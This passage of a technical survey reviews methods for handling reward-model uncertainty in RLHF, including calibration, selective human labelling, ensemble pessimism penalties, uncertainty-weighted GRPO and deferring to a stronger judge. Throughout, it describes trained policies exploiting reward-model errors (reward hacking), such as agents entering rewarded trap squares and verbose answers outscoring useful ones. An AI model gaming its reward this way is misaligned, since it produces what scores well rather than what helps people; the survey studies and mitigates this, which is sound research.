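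Better calibration helped the system choose how many tries to make on each problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01) / log(1 − p) tries, rounded up. That is two tries if p is 0.9 but 44 if it is 0.1. With the uncorrected estimates, the system usually stopped after one try, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 46.7% of MATH problems. With the cautious estimates, it used 36% of the 64-try maximum and solved 62.2%, compared with 64.4% when it always used all 64.

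The labels require a lot of computation instead of human time. Eight solutions to each of 500 questions, with ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, would require 320,000 continuations. The method also works only where a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics, and no program can check whether a conversation about a conflict between privacy and safety ended correctly.

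### Choosing which cases people label

For such conflicts, developers need human labels and have to decide which pairs people should label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with labels from a language model and trains a reward model on them. It then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. It keeps the AI label where the reward model strongly agrees and flips it, without human review, where the model strongly disagrees. People label the pairs just above the flipped ones in this ranking, where the margin is small or mildly negative, and the process repeats with a new reward model.

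The method works well on ordinary data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the reward model reached 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the data. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. In the first task, policies trained on the resulting labels beat the starting policy 58.1% of the time. The figure was 52.5% when people labelled the same number of random pairs, and 55.7% when all the labels were human. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method did better than full human labelling because it removed noisy labels.

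Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data to keep the AI labels from outweighing the human ones, and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy on the first task only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. But eight repetitions gave worse results than four, especially in later rounds, which they attribute to overfitting. They recommend starting with more repetitions and reducing them as human labels accumulate. Collecting the labels over several rounds instead of all at once improved results by up to 4.2%, but required training several reward models.

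This selection could miss labeling errors on rare cases. If GPT-4o mislabels an unusual kind of request and the reward model learns the same mistake, the two agree strongly and the pair isn't selected for human review. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs with strong agreement, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. Automatic flipping could also reverse correct labels. Suppose the AI correctly prefers a refusal to a dangerous request, but thousands of ordinary pairs have taught the reward model to prefer helpful answers. The reward model may disagree strongly, and the method would then reverse one of the few correct labels for such requests.

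Labelling pairs on which the policy and the reward model disagree would catch some of these mistakes, but not the ones both models make. Labelling a random sample from each rare group would catch those too, regardless of the score margins. Part of that sample has to be kept out of training to test the reward model, because the model can fit its training labels and still be overconfident on new cases.

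## Using uncertainty while optimising a model

Even after recalibration and retraining, a policy will write some answers that the reward model has little basis for judging. Developers can make such answers less attractive by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the score:

cautious score = r − k · u,

where r is the estimated reward, u its uncertainty and k the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this pessimism. If a rare kind of answer scores 3 ± 2 and a familiar one 2 ± 0.3, then with k = 1 their cautious scores are 1 and 1.7, so the familiar answer wins. With k below about 0.59, the rare answer would still win.

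The familiar answer can be the better choice despite its lower estimate, because selection favours overrated answers. If the true quality of the policy's answers averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the formula from Gao and colleagues attributes only a fifth of the rare answer's score to real quality, compared with 92% of the familiar one's. The expected quality is then 0.6 for the rare answer and 1.8 for the familiar one. If we knew only the two scores and their errors, and the errors were normal and independent, the rare answer would instead have a 69% chance of being better.

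Pessimism only affects the choice between answers to the same prompt when their uncertainties differ. If every answer has an uncertainty of 2, subtracting k times the uncertainty lowers every score by 2k and leaves the margins unchanged. Pessimism therefore discourages unusual answers, but it doesn't make a policy more careful on an unusual prompt whose answers are all equally uncertain.

### The lowest score or the average

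This line of work on language models started with Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained ensembles of five reward models and compared three ways of combining the scores. For example, the five models might score an unusual answer at 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and a familiar one at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4:

| Rule | Unusual answer | Familiar answer |
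|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 1.6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 1.96 |

Their experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller ones as proxies. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than a single reward model's, and about 75% higher when labels were flipped. The gold score didn't decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain mean when labels were flipped.

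In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and this noticeably limited how much the policy improved. Neither cautious rule guards against the errors that models with the same pretraining tend to share.

### Two formulas with opposite signs

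Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single reward with a distribution of possible rewards and imagine an adversary who can shift it downwards, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the original. The worst the adversary can do is

r_robust = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes

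r_robust = μ − σ² / (2β).

The formula gives roughly the mean score when β is very large, because the adversary can hardly change anything, and approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus a variance penalty with coefficient 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's drift penalty, but note that the two can differ.

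They also derive a Bayesian form. It assumes that an answer's probability of being optimal is proportional to e^(r/β), and averages this over the possible rewards:

r_Bayesian = β · log E[e^(r/β)] = μ + σ² / (2β) in the normal case.

Here uncertainty *raises* the reward, because e^(r/β) grows so fast with r that a chance of a very high reward outweighs an equal chance of a very low one. With β = 1, the robust form gives the answer at 3 ± 2 a reward of 1, and the Bayesian form gives it 5. Both give the answer at 2 ± 0.3 about 2.

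Uncertainty about a reward isn't in itself a reason for caution, because the ordinary training goal is linear in the reward, and averaging over the possible rewards just replaces the reward with its mean, μ. The penalty is a choice to guard against the worst errors, which makes sense when optimisation tends to exploit them.

Hahami and colleagues recommend setting the penalty's coefficient to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it, but this may make the penalty far too strong in practice. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues got their best results with a coefficient of 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. In their reinforcement learning runs, they used a drift penalty of β = 0.01, which would imply a coefficient of 50. The unusual answer in the table would then score 3 − 50 · 4 = −197, although no model scored it below −1. The exact formula gives a more reasonable −0.98, but this result depends almost entirely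 on the lowest of the five models' scores.

Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the normal formula can fall below the lowest score when β is small, and that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which coefficient produces the best policy.

### When the most typical answer wins

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested pessimism without an ensemble. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on a policy's ordinary answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The network's error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward. The policy, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, wrote 512 answers to each question, and each selection rule picked one. The table shows how often the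 selected answer was correct.

| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Adding the penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two that differed from the small network's training data, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked better. This result reflects the quality of the reward model as much as that of pessimism, because the answers the model scored highest on BigBench-Hard were almost always wrong. The result is also worrying for rare cases, because the most typical answer is a bad choice when the usual advice doesn't apply.

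### Giving uncertain rewards less weight

Pan and colleagues, whose quantile intervals measure a reward model's uncertainty, also propose using those intervals in GRPO. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20, while the average of the four answers is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the useful one −0.15, so training discourages the better answer. Their replacement is

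A_i = S / (S + N_i) · (r_i − mean) / √S,

where N_i is the error variance estimated from answer i's interval, and S is the variance of the four scores minus the average error variance.

If the error's standard deviation is 10 for the long answer and 1 for the others, the long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful answer's advantage also falls slightly, from −0.15 to −0.22. It stays negative because the formula still compares each answer with the plain average, which the inflated score of 20 has pulled up to 9. The method therefore limits how strongly the policy imitates the bad answer, but training still discourages the useful one.

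Unlike subtracting a penalty, though, it can respond to rare prompts. If all the answers are equally uncertain and error accounts for half the variance in their scores, every advantage shrinks by 29%. If error accounts for all of it, the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better policies, but its experiments test only how well the model predicts ratings. Pan and colleagues sorted the test answers by uncertainty, kept the most certain half, and measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained:

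| Data set | Random half | Best of 12 other methods | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The intervals evidently help to identify reliable scores, but Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train agents, but on grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. With the settings used in the experiments, an action's score is

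μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h),

where μ is its average estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimators, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators.

In the grid worlds, an agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. It also gets 4 points for entering "trap" squares that it is supposed to avoid. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent trained with ordinary deep Q-learning entered traps 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 episodes. Agents trained with three more conservative algorithms did no better, at 4,301 to 4,367 visits. Discounting reduced visits by 93.6%, to 274. On a smaller grid, an ordinary agent made about 16 visits per episode. Discounting for estimator disagreement alone reduced this to 4, discounting for annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and discounting for both reduced it to about 0.

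The setup made the traps easier to detect than real reward errors would be. Singha gave one of the annotators five times as much noise on trap squares as elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal partly marked the traps. It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. Its true return on the smaller grid was −4.0, exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return of 9.1 suggests it did reach the goal.

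This formula wouldn't work directly on ordinary reward model scores, because its ranking depends on where zero is. If u is the total uncertainty, the answers at 3 ± 2 and 2 ± 0.3 get 1 and 1.5, so the familiar one ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both original scores doesn't change the reward model's preference, but the results become −2.3 and −6.2. The rare answer now ranks higher, because dividing a negative score by a larger uncertainty raises it.

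### Caution at an earlier stage

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more cautious initial training was followed by more reward hacking. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy directly on a fixed set of preferences, using three values of β, the parameter that keeps the policy close to its starting point. They then trained each version against the average score of three small reward models and checked its accuracy on grade-school mathematics. They measured reward hacking by adding up how far the score's relative rise exceeded the relative rise in accuracy. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

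Sahoo and colleagues propose that cautious training narrows the range of answers a policy gives and pushes them into areas that the reward models' training data cover thinly. The reward models then disagree, and the policy learns to exploit their errors. The measurements support only part of this account:

- Disagreement among the reward models did rise with caution, from 1.80 to 2.09.
- The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, was nearly the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what the argument needs.
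- The most cautious version's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data, not the furthest from it.

With only three versions, the results would also line up in increasing order by chance one time in six.

Even if the finding holds up, it isn't direct evidence against penalising uncertainty during reinforcement learning. The experiment made the policy cautious by limiting drift in the first stage, and the second stage maximised the average score with no penalty for disagreement. The second stage's drift penalty also increased with β, so the versions differed in two ways. If policies do exploit disagreement between reward models, that is a reason to penalise it in the second stage. The experiment does suggest that starting from a cautious policy doesn't replace such a penalty.

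### The cost to people in rare situations

Pessimism lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, but in an unusual situation the best answer is often unusual too. For example, someone with a rare disease might ask how to manage it at work. A reply tailored to the disease scores 3 ± 2, while general advice to rest and see a doctor scores 2 ± 0.3. If the estimates are right, the tailored reply is better by 1 point. With β = 1, ordinary training multiplies the odds of the tailored reply over the general one by 2.7. With a penalty of k = 1, training halves them. This is less likely to happen to someone with a common disease, because the reward model has been trained on plenty of tailored replies about it.

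The problem could also sustain itself. Once a policy stops producing tailored replies, people no longer label comparisons that include them, so the reward model's uncertainty about them stays high and the penalty continues to discourage them.

Some penalties are explicitly based on distance from a standard answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's internal features are from the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. A good reply in an uncommon dialect could be far from that average. Yu and colleagues argue that methods that limit a policy's overall drift block better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately but still grows with unfamiliarity, so it doesn't fully avoid the problem.

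Developers could try to counter the pull towards stock answers by rewarding variety. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of image generation methods, describes a system called GARDO that combines an uncertainty penalty with a reward for diversity. But a language model could earn a diversity reward by wording the same general advice differently. It seems better to vary the strength of the uncertainty penalty with the stakes. A strong penalty makes sense for drug doses, where an unusual wrong answer could be far worse than a vague one, but it makes less sense for advice about managing a rare disease at work.

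Nobody seems to have measured how much pessimism disadvantages people in rare situations. Average test scores would barely show the effect, for the same reason that they hide overconfidence in small groups.

### Asking a stronger judge

When a reward model is uncertain about an answer, developers can consult a stronger judge instead of lowering the answer's score. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads two answers together. It outputs a margin, which measures how strongly it prefers one answer, and a separate uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers, makes the decision. They don't use a small margin as the trigger because it may mean that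 people disagree, which a stronger judge can't resolve.

They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
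| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs was about as accurate as sending it a random 42.5%, and took less than half the time. The effect on trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% after reinforcement learning without the judge, 28.5% when the judge decided random comparisons during training, and 29.8% when it decided a similar number chosen for their uncertainty (18.3% of all comparisons).

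The judge can correct only the mistakes it receives, so it misses errors on rare prompts that the reward model treats as familiar and doesn't send. Suppose a reward model gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong and sends 300 to a judge that is right 90% of the time. If those 300 include 120 of the mistakes, accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. If they include only 60, as a random choice would on average, it rises to 83%.

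The safety results show that this is a practical concern. With 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on safety pairs was 90.0% when the most uncertain pairs were chosen and 91.6% when pairs were chosen at random. Random choice may have sent more safety pairs to the judge, but the uncertainty estimate was still poor at finding the safety mistakes that the judge could have corrected.

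Deferring to the judge can also introduce overconfidence, because the method converts the judge's verdict into a probability close to 0 or 1 unless the judge declares a tie. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. Treating those verdicts as 99% certain would produce a margin of 4.6, whereas a margin of 1.3 would match the judge's accuracy. A developer could set the margin from the judge's measured accuracy on similar pairs, but for rare pairs this again requires human labels.

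Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding the labels to the preference data, though they didn't test this. Their policy training run sent 21,363 comparisons to the judge. Labelling these by hand at a minute each would take about 356 hours, and training would have to wait. It would be more practical to save the comparisons and label them between training runs. A developer could also send people comparisons from conversations where a mistake could be especially harmful, such as those that hint at suicide, even when the reward model's uncertainty is low.
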